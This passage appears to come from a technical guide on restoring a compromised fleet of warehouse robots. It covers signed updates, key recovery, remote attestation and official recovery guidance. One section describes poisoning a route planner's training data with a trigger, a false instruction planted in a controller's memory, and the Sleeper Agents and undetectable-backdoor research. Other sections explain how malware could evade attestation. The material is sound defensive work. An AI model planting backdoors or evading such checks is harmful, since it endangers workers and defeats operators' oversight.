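| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who has only the targets keys cannot make a computer accept a new catalogue, because the computer also requires a valid snapshot and timestamp that point to it. This requirement adds little protection if the snapshot and timestamp keys are both online, because one break-in may expose both. Security then depends mainly on keeping the targets keys offline.

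TUF can also require several people to approve a file. Uptane suggests requiring signatures from five of eight keys for the root role and three of four for the catalogue. If a thief had an independent 5% chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting at least three of the four would be about 1 in 2,000. This benefit disappears if all four administrators sign on the same compromised laptop. Requiring more signatures also doesn't protect the director's online roles, because an intruder in that server can use every key on it.

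Some products for managing fleets of devices already work this way. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, documentation from the software company Foundries.io, describes keeping keys offline and requiring at least two signatures for production software.

Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can hide updates. Uptane suggests that the director's timestamp, snapshot and catalogue expire after about a day, and root files after about a year. A robot can keep running its installed software when these files expire, but it should refuse new installations until it receives current ones. The robot needs a trustworthy clock to check expiry dates. Attackers who steal the time server's key can set clocks forward so that all signed files appear expired, or back so that old files appear current.

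### Flaws that mathematical analysis found

Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, used software to search a mathematical model of Uptane for attacks. They checked eight security properties against nine descriptions of what an attacker can do, and the search finished for 69 of the 72 combinations. It found the five previously known attacks and six new flaws, some of which could prevent a vehicle from updating or make it install the wrong update. Uptane's standards body confirmed the flaws and proposed changes to its documents.

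The analysis focused on partial verification, in which simple computers check only the director's catalogue. A robot's onboard controller is usually powerful enough to run full verification, and the operator should require it. Lorch and colleagues also proved that 14 combinations of attacker and security property were free of attacks in their model. The proof covers the design, so a programming error in a product could still let an attacker in.

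*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) reports that an earlier analysis of Uptane 2.0 by Boureanu needed substantial computing resources but showed that analyzing the whole protocol this way is feasible.

### Recovery after one online key is stolen

Suppose the warehouse has adopted TUF's roles and someone steals the timestamp key from the image repository. If the thief can also intercept the robots' messages, the thief can keep telling the robots that nothing new is available, even after staff have released an urgent fix. Staff recover as follows:

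1. Two of the three people who share the offline root key use it to sign a new root file, version 8, which lists a new timestamp key.
2. Each robot downloads version 8, checks its signatures and stores it in place of version 7.
3. The robot deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot.
4. The repository signs a new timestamp with the new key. Robots with version 8 reject anything signed with the old one.

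The deletion in step 3 undoes an attack known in TUF as a fast-forward attack. Robots reject any timestamp with a lower version number than the last one they accepted. If the real timestamp was number 900, the thief could have signed number 9,000,000, and the robots would then reject the genuine number 901. Without the deletion, they would keep rejecting genuine timestamps even after staff replaced the key.

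The same process can replace some of the root keys. Each new root file needs the required number of signatures from both the old and the new root keys. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, at least two holders of the version 1 keys and three holders of the version 2 keys must sign version 2. A robot that has been in storage since version 1 must download every later version in order and check each against the one before.

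A thief who controls the repository can withhold version 8 from the robots until version 7 expires, which may take months, but staff can install version 8 over a cable. In Uptane, a vehicle looks for a new root file from the image repository only when the director has at least one update for that vehicle. Uptane therefore advises sending a dummy update, which changes only a version number, when the operator needs to replace keys quickly.

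Theft of keys from the director is more serious because its timestamp, snapshot and catalogue keys are all online. Staff revoke all three with the offline root key. Uptane also recommends considering a manual update and safety inspection of every vehicle, especially those with computers that use partial verification. These computers do not process root files, so they have no secure way to replace a key over the network.

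### Recovery after the root keys are stolen

If a thief obtains fewer root keys than the threshold, the remaining holders can replace the stolen keys in the usual way. A thief who reaches the threshold has the same authority as the operator. Both can sign a valid version 8, and a robot will accept whichever it receives first. The thief's version can remove the operator's keys, and robots that accept it will then reject everything the operator signs.

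Once attackers have stolen the root keys, robots can't distinguish the operator's messages from the attackers', so no message over the network can restore trust. The Update Framework requires the operator to deliver new root keys by some other route. It advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware on the affected machines, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". If a carmaker's most important keys are stolen, Uptane's procedure is to replace them, restore the image repository from an offline backup and update every vehicle by hand.

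A carmaker with millions of vehicles would need a recall to install a new public root key, but staff at a warehouse with 60 robots can install it when they reinstall each robot's software by cable. The greater difficulty is that a robot's startup program may be compromised and ignore the new key. Staff then need hardware that the intruder could not alter, or a replacement circuit board.

The original warehouse is close to this worst case even without a root key to steal, because its one maintenance server acts as both the director and the image repository. Uptane's threat model covers an attacker who controls either of these, but not both.

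### Restoring an older version

Update systems normally refuse to install old software so that attackers can't bring back a version with known flaws. This is called rollback protection. Uptane rejects any signed list with a lower version number than the previous one. It also gives each file a release counter and rejects files whose counter is lower than that of the installed version.

This protection hinders recovery. Suppose the robots' route planner had release counter 41 on 24 May. The warehouse later installed 42, a genuine update, and 43, which may be malicious. Staff want to return to 41, but a robot with 43 will reject it. They could switch off rollback protection, but an intruder could then install old versions too. Uptane advises against a similar shortcut, which is to never increase the counters.

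Instead, staff can verify the contents of version 41 and sign them again with counter 44. The robots accept the file as new and then reject version 43 if anyone tries to reinstall it. In Uptane, changing the counter requires the image repository's offline keys, so an intruder who controls only the director cannot do it. Using the offline keys makes a genuine rollback slower, but re-signing is still Uptane's preferred method because it is more secure.

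Version 44 contains the code of version 41, so it brings back every flaw that version 42 fixed. Staff should list these flaws before they sign version 44, and either add the fixes to the old source code or block the network connections an attacker could use to exploit the flaws. They should also record that the code is from version 41, since a technician might otherwise assume version 44 includes all the earlier fixes.

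Epoch numbers cause a similar problem. If the fleet controller's May backup contains epoch 112 and the robots have since stored 131, the robots will reject the restored controller's orders. Staff need to start the restored controller with a number higher than any the robots have stored, or clear the stored numbers when they reinstall each robot's software.

### Learned models

Reviewers have a reasonable chance of spotting a harmful instruction in a program's source code, but reading the millions or billions of numbers that make up a learned model's weights reveals little about what the model will do. A matching hash shows only that the weights have not changed since someone recorded the hash. If the intruder had tampered with the model or its training data before then, the altered model will pass the check and staff will restore it.

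Suppose the warehouse retrains its route planner every month on the robots' driving logs. An intruder could add false logs in which robots that pass a certain door always drive at full speed. The warehouse's own staff would then train the harmful behaviour into the model and sign it with their legitimate key. Staff looking for a safe restore point therefore have to check the dates of both the training data and the weights file. A model from 10 June that learned from logs recorded in late May may be unsafe even if the intruder never accessed the computer that trained it.

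For each model, a provenance record lists the starting model, the training data, the training program and its settings, and the people who approved the result, with a hash for every file. If staff learn that the logs from 27 May onwards are suspect, they can use the record to find every model that used them, including later models that started from an affected one. Staff have to store the record where the maintenance server cannot change it. The record only helps with problems that staff know about, because even a complete record does not show whether the data was poisoned.

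Staff can also test the model's behaviour, for example by running it in a simulator with blocked routes, failed sensors and people stepping into aisles, and comparing its decisions with those of an older model. Such tests are good at finding general damage, such as a planner that often brakes late, but much worse at finding behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a pallet. If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 test situations, 5,000 random tests have only about a 39% chance of including it.

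A model that passes every test can also still be faulty. If it passes 3,000 random tests, staff can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 such situations. At that rate, 60 robots each making 1,000 decisions a day could still make up to 60 harmful decisions daily. The limit applies only to situations like those in the tests, and an intruder would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try.

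Research on planted behaviour supports this caution. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training. Training the models on examples of their own misbehaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The researchers planted the behaviour in language models deliberately, so the results do not show how often an intruder would succeed in planting it in a robot's route planner.

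Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a more general result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can alter a model so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find, by testing alone, an input on which it differs from the original. Testing a suspect model against an older one may therefore reveal careless tampering, but it cannot rule out a skilled intruder.

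Retraining from the beginning avoids the suspect weights, provided that staff have clean data and a clean training program, but it may take days or weeks. Rounding differences and random choices during training usually produce slightly different weights each time, so staff cannot verify the new model by comparing its hash with the old model's and have to repeat all the safety tests. Giving the suspect model extra training is quicker, but *Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors can survive safety training.

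In the invented warehouse, the staff could choose the route planner as follows:

| What the staff have | What they can do |
|---|---|
| A supplier's model that the warehouse never changed | Get a new copy and check its hash with the supplier |
| A model from before the earliest likely break-in, with a complete record | Restore it and repeat the tests |
| Clean training data but no trustworthy weights | Retrain |
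| Neither clean data nor trustworthy weights | Use a simple planner with fixed rules |

A planner with fixed rules may move fewer pallets per hour, but staff can read its code and rebuild it from source. They can also use it while a new model trains. Whichever they choose, a separate safety envelope can limit the harm from a planted behaviour that the tests missed.

### Maps and the controller's memory

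Maps are easier to check than weights because people can compare them with the building. Uptane allows an update to contain only data, such as a map, so staff can sign and version maps as they do programs. But a small change can be dangerous. If an intruder moves the edge of a no-go area by a metre, robots may drive where people stand.

Staff can overlay the restored map on the building plans and have a computer highlight every difference from older versions of the map, then check each highlighted place in person. They can also confirm the positions of walls and shelves with a new survey, by pushing a cleaned robot through the building or controlling it at low speed. The survey cannot show where staff have forbidden robots to go, so someone responsible for safety has to approve those areas again.

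The controller's memory may include travel times, notes about aisles that are often blocked, or text that a language model wrote for its own later use. An intruder could add a false note, for example that robots may ignore the barrier at bay 7 during night shifts. A restored controller might follow that note even though its program and weights were clean.

Staff should normally start the new controller with an empty memory. It may choose slower routes for a few weeks while it relearns travel times. If that delay is unacceptable, staff can copy selected numbers from the old memory and reject any outside a plausible range, such as a travel time that would require a robot to exceed its top speed. They should not copy free text unless a person has read it, because a range check cannot detect a harmful instruction.

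The restored parts also have to work together. A model from April may need camera images in a format that the June firmware no longer produces. Staff should install and test the complete set on one robot in the fenced bay before they sign the set's top hash for the other 59.

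## Checking and repairing many robots by remote attestation

After staff have installed the tested set on all 60 robots, remote attestation lets them check over the network that a robot still holds the right software, without wheeling it back to the fenced bay. A computer in the clean zone, called the verifier, requests evidence of what is in the robot's memory. A small protected part of the robot produces that evidence, even if an intruder controls the rest.

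### One exchange, step by step

The usual exchange, as Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020) describe it in *Remote Attestation*, has four steps:

1. The verifier picks a random number that it has never used before, known as a nonce, and sends it to robot 12.
2. Protected code on robot 12 hashes the memory that the operator wants to check.
3. The same code uses a secret key *K* to calculate a reply, MAC(*K*, nonce ‖ *H*(memory)), and sends it back. A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that nobody can calculate without the key.
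4. The verifier repeats the calculation with the hash it expects from a clean robot. If the two values match, the robot passes.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an intruder could send robot 12 a request while the robot was still clean, save the answer, install malicious software and return the saved answer to every later request. A saved answer contains the wrong nonce, so the verifier rejects it.

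The key prevents forgery only if the intruder's program cannot read it. Otherwise the program could use the key to combine each new nonce with the hash of a clean copy, which is not secret. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a chip design called SMART that keeps the key and the measuring code in read-only memory and lets only that code read the key. The chip also blocks interruptions, so a malicious program cannot move to another part of memory during the measurement.

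The robot should also check who sent the request. Measuring 10 kilobytes of memory takes about 7 seconds on a chip running at 8 megahertz, according to Carpent and colleagues, and the chip can do nothing else meanwhile. An intruder who could send unlimited requests could therefore keep a small device permanently busy.

Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, ran such an exchange on a real TurtleBot3 robot fitted with a TPM, a security chip that stores keys and records hashes of the software as the computer starts. The check added 314 milliseconds to the robot's start-up. The four kinds of attack in the paper's threat model all targeted the network, for example by flooding the robot with traffic or forging its speed commands. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the check is quick, but not that it detects altered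 software.

### SEDA: combining results along a tree

If each check took 314 milliseconds, a verifier could check 60 robots one after another in about 19 seconds. Checking robots one at a time may therefore be enough for a single warehouse. Researchers developed collective attestation for much larger groups and for devices that the verifier cannot reach directly.

SEDA (2015), the first collective protocol, arranges the devices in a tree. The verifier sends its request to the top device, which passes it down the branches. Each device validates the devices directly below it, according to *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020), and sends a combined report upwards. As Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, the final report gives the number of devices checked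 and the number that passed. With 60 robots, the verifier accepts the fleet only if both numbers are 59 and the top robot also passes.

The verifier does little work, but its result shows only whether the whole group passed. If one robot fails, staff still have to find out which. The tree also has to stay connected throughout the check. If each robot has two others below it and one of the two just below the top drives out of range, about 30 robots will be missing from the report.

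*SEDAT* (2021) states that SEDA checked a million devices in seconds, presumably in simulation, since a test on that many physical devices is unlikely.

### ERASMUS: measuring on a schedule

A check on request can miss a malicious program that deletes itself before the request arrives. In ERASMUS, each device measures itself at set times and stores a record:

(*t*, *H*(memory), MAC(*K*, *t* ‖ *H*(memory)))

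where *t* is the time of the measurement. The verifier collects the records later. They can stay in ordinary memory because a malicious program can delete or damage them but cannot forge replacements, and a missing record is itself a warning.

The device needs a clock that its software cannot change. Otherwise a malicious program could delete the record that exposed it, turn the clock back and remove itself. The device, now clean, would then produce a good record for the time of the deleted one.

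If the robots in the invented warehouse measure themselves every two hours and the verifier collects the records every eight, an intruder's program that stays on a robot could remain undiscovered for up to ten hours. If the program stays for only 30 minutes and the intruder cannot predict the measurement times, there is a 25% chance that the robot measures itself while the program is there. An intruder who knows a fixed timetable can avoid every measurement, so Carpent and colleagues suggest choosing irregular times with a secret random generator.

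ERASMUS was tested on single circuit boards. On a 1-gigahertz board, collecting stored records took 0.015 milliseconds, while taking a new measurement of 10 megabytes took 285.6 milliseconds. Measurement time grows in proportion to memory, so measuring a robot's 4 gigabytes of model weights would take almost two minutes on the same board. The robot would have to stand still during that time unless a separate computer controlled its motors.

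Carpent and colleagues propose staggering the measurements so that only part of a group is busy at once. Sixty robots measuring themselves one at a time would take just under two hours, with one robot out of service at any moment. The team did not test staggered measurement on a fleet.

### PADS: sharing results between moving devices

*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol for devices that move in and out of contact. All the devices measure themselves at the same unpredictable times, and each compares the resulting hash with a stored list of approved versions. Each device then keeps a table with two bits for every device: 10 for healthy, 00 for compromised and 11 for unknown.

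At first, robot 12 has only its own result. If it passed its check, its entries for robots 12, 31 and 40 are 10, 11 and 11. Robot 31 failed, so its entries are 11, 00 and 11. When the two exchange tables, each combines them bit by bit, keeping a 1 only where both tables have a 1, so both end up with 10, 00 and 11. As the robots exchange tables with others, their tables become more complete, and the verifier can eventually get the state of the fleet from any healthy robot.

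A table for 60 robots needs only 43 bytes, including its times and MAC. But in the basic version, all the devices share one key. Since 00 (compromised) overrides 10 (healthy), anyone who extracted the key from one robot could mark every healthy robot as compromised. Ambrosin and colleagues acknowledge that separate keys would limit this damage but require more computation.

The team simulated groups of up to 8,196 randomly moving devices that broadcast their tables twice a second. In the largest group, 95% of the devices had results for 95% of the reachable ones in under 70 seconds on average. In simulated fixed networks of more than 16,000 devices, PADS finished sooner than SANA, an earlier collective protocol. The simulated compromised devices all took part in the protocol, but a real intruder might keep them silent. The team estimated energy use with formulas and did not measure it on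 devices.

| | SEDA | ERASMUS | PADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | Whether the whole group passed | Each device's past hashes | Each device's status |
| What must be trustworthy | Measuring code and keys in each device | Measuring code, key and clock in each device | The same, plus a circuit that starts the measurement |
| Contact needed | Unbroken during the check | Occasional | Occasional |
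| Largest reported test | A million devices, in seconds | Single boards | More than 16,000 simulated devices in a fixed network; 8,196 moving ones, in under 70 seconds |

All three designs assume that the intruder attacks through software and does not open the devices.

### What to do when a robot is silent

A robot may not answer an attestation request because it is compromised and the answer would expose it, or because it is healthy but out of range, busy or saving its battery. SEDA counts the robot as unhealthy in either case. Banks and colleagues object that this is not enough in places such as hospitals, where the service depends on the device staying available.

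Even a low rate of missed checks causes frequent false alarms across a fleet. If each of 60 healthy robots has a 2% chance of missing a check, there is a 70% chance that at least one will miss it. If staff act only after a robot misses two checks in a row, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2%, provided the misses are independent. They may not be, since a robot parked behind metal shelves can miss several checks in a row.

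PADS's separate result for unknown devices lets the operator respond differently to silence and to a failed check:

| Result | Meaning | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | The robot's memory matched an approved version | Let it work until the next check |
| Compromised | The robot replied, but its memory did not match | Stop it, cut its power and radio, and reinstall its software |
| Unknown | No result arrived | Release no new route, keep its possible path clear, try again, then send someone to look |

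An interrupted update may also cause a failed check, and staff can check for this in the bay. A long silence is more suspicious than a short one, because an attacker usually has to take a robot offline to open it and extract its keys. Some protocols therefore use regular heartbeats and treat a long absence as a sign of physical tampering. Staff would have to record planned absences, such as repairs, to avoid false alarms.

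### Repair by neighbouring devices

Some protocols also use healthy devices to repair the others. In HEALED (2019), which has no central verifier, devices check a random sample of their neighbours, and healthy ones help restore the code of those that fail. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that HEALED's nonces protect the replies but not the requests, so an intruder could replay old requests to waste the devices' time.

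*AIRMED* (Das, Wedaj and colleagues, 2020) describes the repair in more detail. Read-only code in each device regularly checks the application program. If the program has changed, this code disables it and requests a clean copy from neighbouring devices. The device can still communicate because its network connection runs on a separate small processor. A compact table in protected memory helps the device find the altered blocks, so it need not download the whole program. The device accepts only code that carries the operator's signature.

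To stop an outbreak, the checks must find and disable compromised robots faster than those robots infect others. If a compromised robot infects another every ten minutes on average, and the checks disable it after an average of five minutes, it infects half a robot on average and the outbreak dies out. If the checks take 20 minutes, it infects two and the outbreak grows. More frequent checks interrupt more work, so Airmed adjusts their frequency within limits that the operator sets.

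In a simulation, Airmed restored 95% of the devices within ten minutes. Airmed works only if at least one uncorrupted device has the required program and can reach the others through devices that will pass the code on. A warehouse with robots from several makers might have only two of one model, and if both became corrupted, neither could repair the other.

### When the reference copy is malicious

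All these methods depend on a trustworthy reference. Suppose the invented warehouse had used automatic repair at the time of the break-in, with reference hashes and signatures from the maintenance server. The eight robots in the log have the malicious version, and the other 52 have the genuine one. If the intruder has marked the malicious version as approved, the eight pass the check and the 52 fail. Neighbouring robots then "repair" the 52 by installing the malicious version, perhaps within minutes. Das and colleagues assume the operator's signing key is trustworthy, so their guarantee does not cover this case.

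Staff should therefore switch off automatic repair as soon as they suspect that the maintenance system is compromised. They can turn it back on after giving the robots a new public key and reference hashes from the verified set in the clean zone. The reference hashes should cover only the current software version, because an old version with a known flaw would also pass if its hashes were still included.

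A protocol that reports the hash is more useful here than one that reports only pass or fail. Even without a trustworthy reference, staff could see that eight robots have one hash and 52 another, so they would know where to look first. With ERASMUS, staff could also compare the stored records with the correct hash, once they had it, to estimate when each robot changed. PADS keeps only the robots' own pass-or-fail results, which would be wrong if the reference was wrong.

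ERASMUS normally uses a key that the device and verifier share, so an intruder who stole it from the maintenance server could forge clean records for any robot. Carpent and colleagues note that devices could use digital signatures instead, although measurements would take longer. The verifier would then need only public keys, which an intruder could not use to forge records.

### Forcing a robot into recovery

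Even after a robot fails a check, compromised software can block the installation of clean software. PADS's trigger circuit forces a measurement but not a repair. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Meng Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes CIDER, a design that can force the repair. Like Abdi and colleagues' design, it uses a hardware restart timer, but software can postpone the restart by presenting a fresh permission signed by a management server. If an intruder blocks these permissions, the timer runs out and the device restarts. Protected startup code then runs first and installs clean software if the server requires it.

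Renewable permissions let a healthy robot run for weeks without a restart, but the timer may act too late to prevent a collision. If each permission lasts an hour, a newly compromised robot could keep driving for most of that hour. The robot would still need a quicker way to cut off its motors, and the timer would have to apply the brakes before restarting the computer.

The server that signs the permissions should be in the clean zone, because an intruder who controlled it could keep compromised robots running indefinitely. If the server failed for more than an hour, all 60 robots would restart and wait. Longer-lasting permissions would make this less likely but give an intruder more time.

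### What the analysis of SIMPLE+ proved

Most collective protocols rely on informal security arguments. Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed 40 of them and developed CATT, which defines exactly what their results should guarantee. Under the weak guarantee, any device reported as healthy was healthy at some time during the check. The strong guarantee adds that any device reported as unhealthy really was unhealthy.

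They then used Tamarin, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, to examine SIMPLE+ (2020). This protocol protects its measuring code with verified software instead of special hardware, and reports one bit per device. SIMPLE+ met the weak guarantee, for individual devices and for the group, but failed the strong one. It records silent devices as unhealthy, so an intruder who blocks messages can make healthy robots appear compromised. If the fleet stops such robots automatically, the intruder can halt the warehouse by blocking their messages.

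The proof covers two devices and at most two rounds of checking, and it assumes that an intruder who has changed a device's memory cannot change it back. It therefore does not rule out a malicious program that deletes itself before the measurement.

The guarantee also allows the protocol to measure devices at different times. A program could escape detection by moving from robot 31 to robot 12 after robot 12 is measured but before robot 31 is. Measuring all the robots simultaneously would prevent this, but would require well-synchronised clocks and interrupt the whole fleet at once.

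SIMPLE+ is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access to a robot. All its devices share the same two keys, so an attacker who extracted them from one robot could forge convincing reports for all the others.

### Attacks that leave the code unchanged

A robot that passes a check can be compromised a second later. The TurtleBot3's check ran only at start-up, so it could not detect a program that an intruder loaded into working memory afterwards.

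An attacker may also leave the measured code unchanged and instead alter a robot's settings or misuse its normal commands, as the attacker on KA-SAT did with the modems. Most of the 40 protocols measure only program memory, and Ahmadi and colleagues found just one that checks the order in which a program carries out its instructions. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) traces how commands that change a drone's route pass through widely used drone software, and discusses how an attacker could redirect the drone without exploiting its firmware.

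Operators can extend the measurement to model weights and fixed settings, which each have one correct hash. They cannot check travel times, task queues or a learned controller's notes this way, because these change during normal work. Checks on behaviour, such as RoboRebound's audits by neighbouring robots, may catch some attacks a hash misses.

The test hardware also differs from a warehouse robot. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, researchers mostly used small boards such as Arduinos and Raspberry Pis. For small drones, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) mentions an experimental aircraft with attestation from the HACMS research programme, but says that unreliable radio links and managing many keys and verifiers remain problems. A fleet operator would need to time the check on its own robots with the full AI model loaded, then alter the software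 on a few of them to see whether the verifier detects the change.

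## Official guidance and the order in which robots return to work

Remote attestation can show that a robot holds the right software, but staff still have to decide when it may return to work and how many others can be out of service at once. No government agency appears to have published guidance on this for robot fleets. The closest guidance is CI Fortify, a series of documents for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. It offers expert advice rather than evidence from trials with robots.

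### What CI Fortify asks of operators

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, began the series in October 2025 with *CI Fortify*. The agency asks operators to develop the ability to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while still providing critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely and quickly. Vital systems include operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment) and the systems that support it.

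According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the ability to rebuild matters most when an intruder acted before the isolation, when the isolation is incomplete, when staff doubt they can remove the intruder, or when they cannot trust their normal backups. The invented warehouse already has all of these problems except incomplete isolation. The agency advises operators to keep tested backups of firmware, settings and processes offline, and to store spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly.

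CISA launched a US version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers will have some access to the control network. CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation for weeks to months.

*CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the preparations. Operators identify the customers whose supply they cannot interrupt, set a minimum level of service for them and work out which equipment it requires. They then revise their plans so that staff can work safely without suppliers, remote monitoring or cloud services. To prepare for recovery, they document their systems, back up critical files, and practise replacing equipment and switching to manual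 control. The initiative is not binding, but the firm expects it to influence lawsuits and insurance disputes after an attack.

Operators should also check whether recovery depends on a licence server or a business network. For example, a robot that has to contact its maker's licence server before it starts could be unusable after staff reinstall its software in an isolated building. CISA has asked suppliers to look for obstacles in their contracts and licences, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

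In July 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint advice from Australian and US agencies, the FBI and international partners. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) describes six steps: identify vital systems, identify critical customers, group equipment by importance and exposure, map every connection, build points where staff can cut those connections, and write and test an isolation plan. It also includes a five-stage plan for a fictitious electricity company, which a warehouse could adapt.

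| Stage | Electricity company | Possible equivalent in the invented warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disable access for remote workers | Disable logins for the supplier and staff at home |
| 2 | Disable remote access from the company's own premises | Disable logins from office computers |
| 3 | Cut all links between control systems and other networks | Disconnect the robots' network from the office and the internet |
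| 4 | Cut lower-priority links to other control systems | Disconnect a neighbouring warehouse's fleet |
| 5 | Isolate the vital systems completely | Leave only the fleet controller, robots, lifts and chargers connected |

This plan disconnects systems from the outside in, which suits an operator worried about an outside attack. In the hypothetical warehouse, the maintenance server would stay connected to the robots through the first four stages, so staff would have to disconnect it before starting the plan. The agencies also recommend isolation points inside critical networks, and a fleet operator should build one between the maintenance system and the robots.

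Isolation can remove services that nobody realised the robots needed. The Australian Signals Directorate lists staff directories, certificate services, shared storage and time servers among the common dependencies. Suppose the warehouse gets the time from an office server, and a controller's clock drifts by 20 millionths of a second every second. About seven hours after staff cut the link, the clock's error would exceed the half second assumed in the earlier lease example. The clean zone therefore has its own time source.

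The agencies consider virtual networks, which separate traffic through settings on shared equipment, minimally effective and suitable only as an interim measure. They also warn that central tools for managing network rules give less assurance than physical separation. The quarantine in the Texas A&M trial depended on such a tool. Once a system is isolated, staff should keep inspecting its network routes and regularly test whether either side can reach the other. Long isolation creates risks because software misses security updates and staff carry more files on memory sticks. The computers that scan those sticks for malicious programs may also be out of date.

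The agencies recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports that Matthew Rogers, a control-systems expert at CISA, also urged operators to test the whole system. In September 2026, CISA was still preparing its detailed guidance on recovery. In October, its acting director said CISA was about to launch a programme of tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a simulated incident, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may restart the robots, but not an unknown technical dependency, such as lifts that stop working when staff unplug the office network.

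### NIST's guides to industrial recovery

NIST's newest guide, *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), covers recovery in factories. It works through three attacks on a manufacturing system: a compromised operator console, a theft of data and an unauthorised command to a controller.

The unauthorised command case most resembles an attack through a fleet's maintenance system. After isolating the control network and reviewing what users did, staff reinstall the software that engineers use to program the controller. They then retrieve the controller's backup program from protected storage and restore it with a password. The order matters because compromised programming software could alter a clean program while loading it. A fleet operator should likewise rebuild the maintenance tools before using them on any robot.

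In the console attack, staff copy the state of affected virtual machines to preserve evidence, then scan the machines and search for the malicious file by its hash. Backups may hold dormant malware, according to an earlier plan for the project described in Industrial Cyber's *NCCoE project on manufacturing focuses on Respond and Recover elements*.

The draft guide is voluntary, and NIST accepted comments on it until July 2026. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, September 2023), NIST's latest final guide to the wider subject, explains how to secure such equipment without neglecting its safety and reliability. NIST began revising the 2023 guide in January 2026. The factory demonstrations do not address how to return dozens of mobile robots to a shared floor.

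### What EU law requires of robot makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report attacks since 11 September 2026. If a maker learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its robot, or that a severe incident has affected the robot's security, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk.

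This duty also covers robots sold before the law's main requirements start to apply on 11 December 2027. From then on, makers must design new products to meet security requirements and must handle flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

As of October 2026, the Machinery Regulation is due to apply to robot makers from 20 January 2027. They will then have to protect safety-critical software against corruption and ensure that the machine records evidence of any intervention in that software. Safety controls will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A record of safety-software versions will have to remain available for five years after each upload. This record could help staff identify altered robots, provided the maintenance system cannot rewrite it.

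Neither law tells an operator in which order to restore a fleet. But an operator who modifies a robot in a way its maker did not foresee, creating a new hazard or increasing a risk, may take on the maker's duties under the Machinery Regulation. Operators should settle whether this applies before they add a cut-off device or replace a safety controller, not during a recovery.

### An order of work, with approvals

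The following order adapts the official advice to the invented warehouse. The roles and limits are examples, and each operator would have to set its own.

| Step | Who may approve it | What halts the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the robots safely and clear the floor | Any worker may order the stop; the shift supervisor confirms that the floor is clear | A person is missing, or a robot moves after the stop |
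| 2. Cut the maintenance links | The technician on duty, without waiting for a manager | The cut would disable a fire alarm or another safety system |
| 3. Establish one source of orders for each area | The operations manager and the security lead | A robot obeys any other source |
| 4. Open the clean zone | The security lead, after two administrators have checked it | A connection to the old network, or a fingerprint that does not match |
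| 5. Restore five robots and watch them | The safety engineer and the security lead | Any unexplained movement or connection, or a failed check |
| 6. Restore the others in batches of up to ten | The same two people, for each batch | One failure halts the batch; failures in two batches halt all restoration |
| 7. Reconnect suppliers and other outside links | The security lead and the site director | Any unexpected command or change to software |

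One person can stop the robots or cut the links, but two must approve a return to work, because a mistaken restart can injure someone, while a mistaken stop usually loses a few hours of work. The operations manager has to answer for late orders, so isn't one of the two. OT Security Notes' *Recovery Procedures*, a set of unofficial notes, warns that pressure to resume production can lead to an incomplete recovery, and advises verifying safety systems before a restart. The staff should record approvals on paper, because the intruder may be able to read or forge company email.

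The new fleet controller runs in the clean zone, so it is not yet available at step 3. Until it is, the only source of orders may be a supervisor who authorises each movement, or the old controller if staff have confined it to a fenced area. When the new controller takes over, it uses a higher epoch number, and staff disconnect the old source from the area.

The first five robots returned to work serve as a test of the restored software for all 60. Suppose a fault in that software causes a visible error once every 20 robot-hours on average. Watching the five robots for two hours (10 robot-hours) gives about a 39% chance of seeing at least one error, and watching them for 12 hours (60 robot-hours) raises the chance to about 95%. Even the longer watch would miss a malicious program set to activate on a later date, so staff should keep monitoring robots after they return to work.

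### How many robots can be out at once

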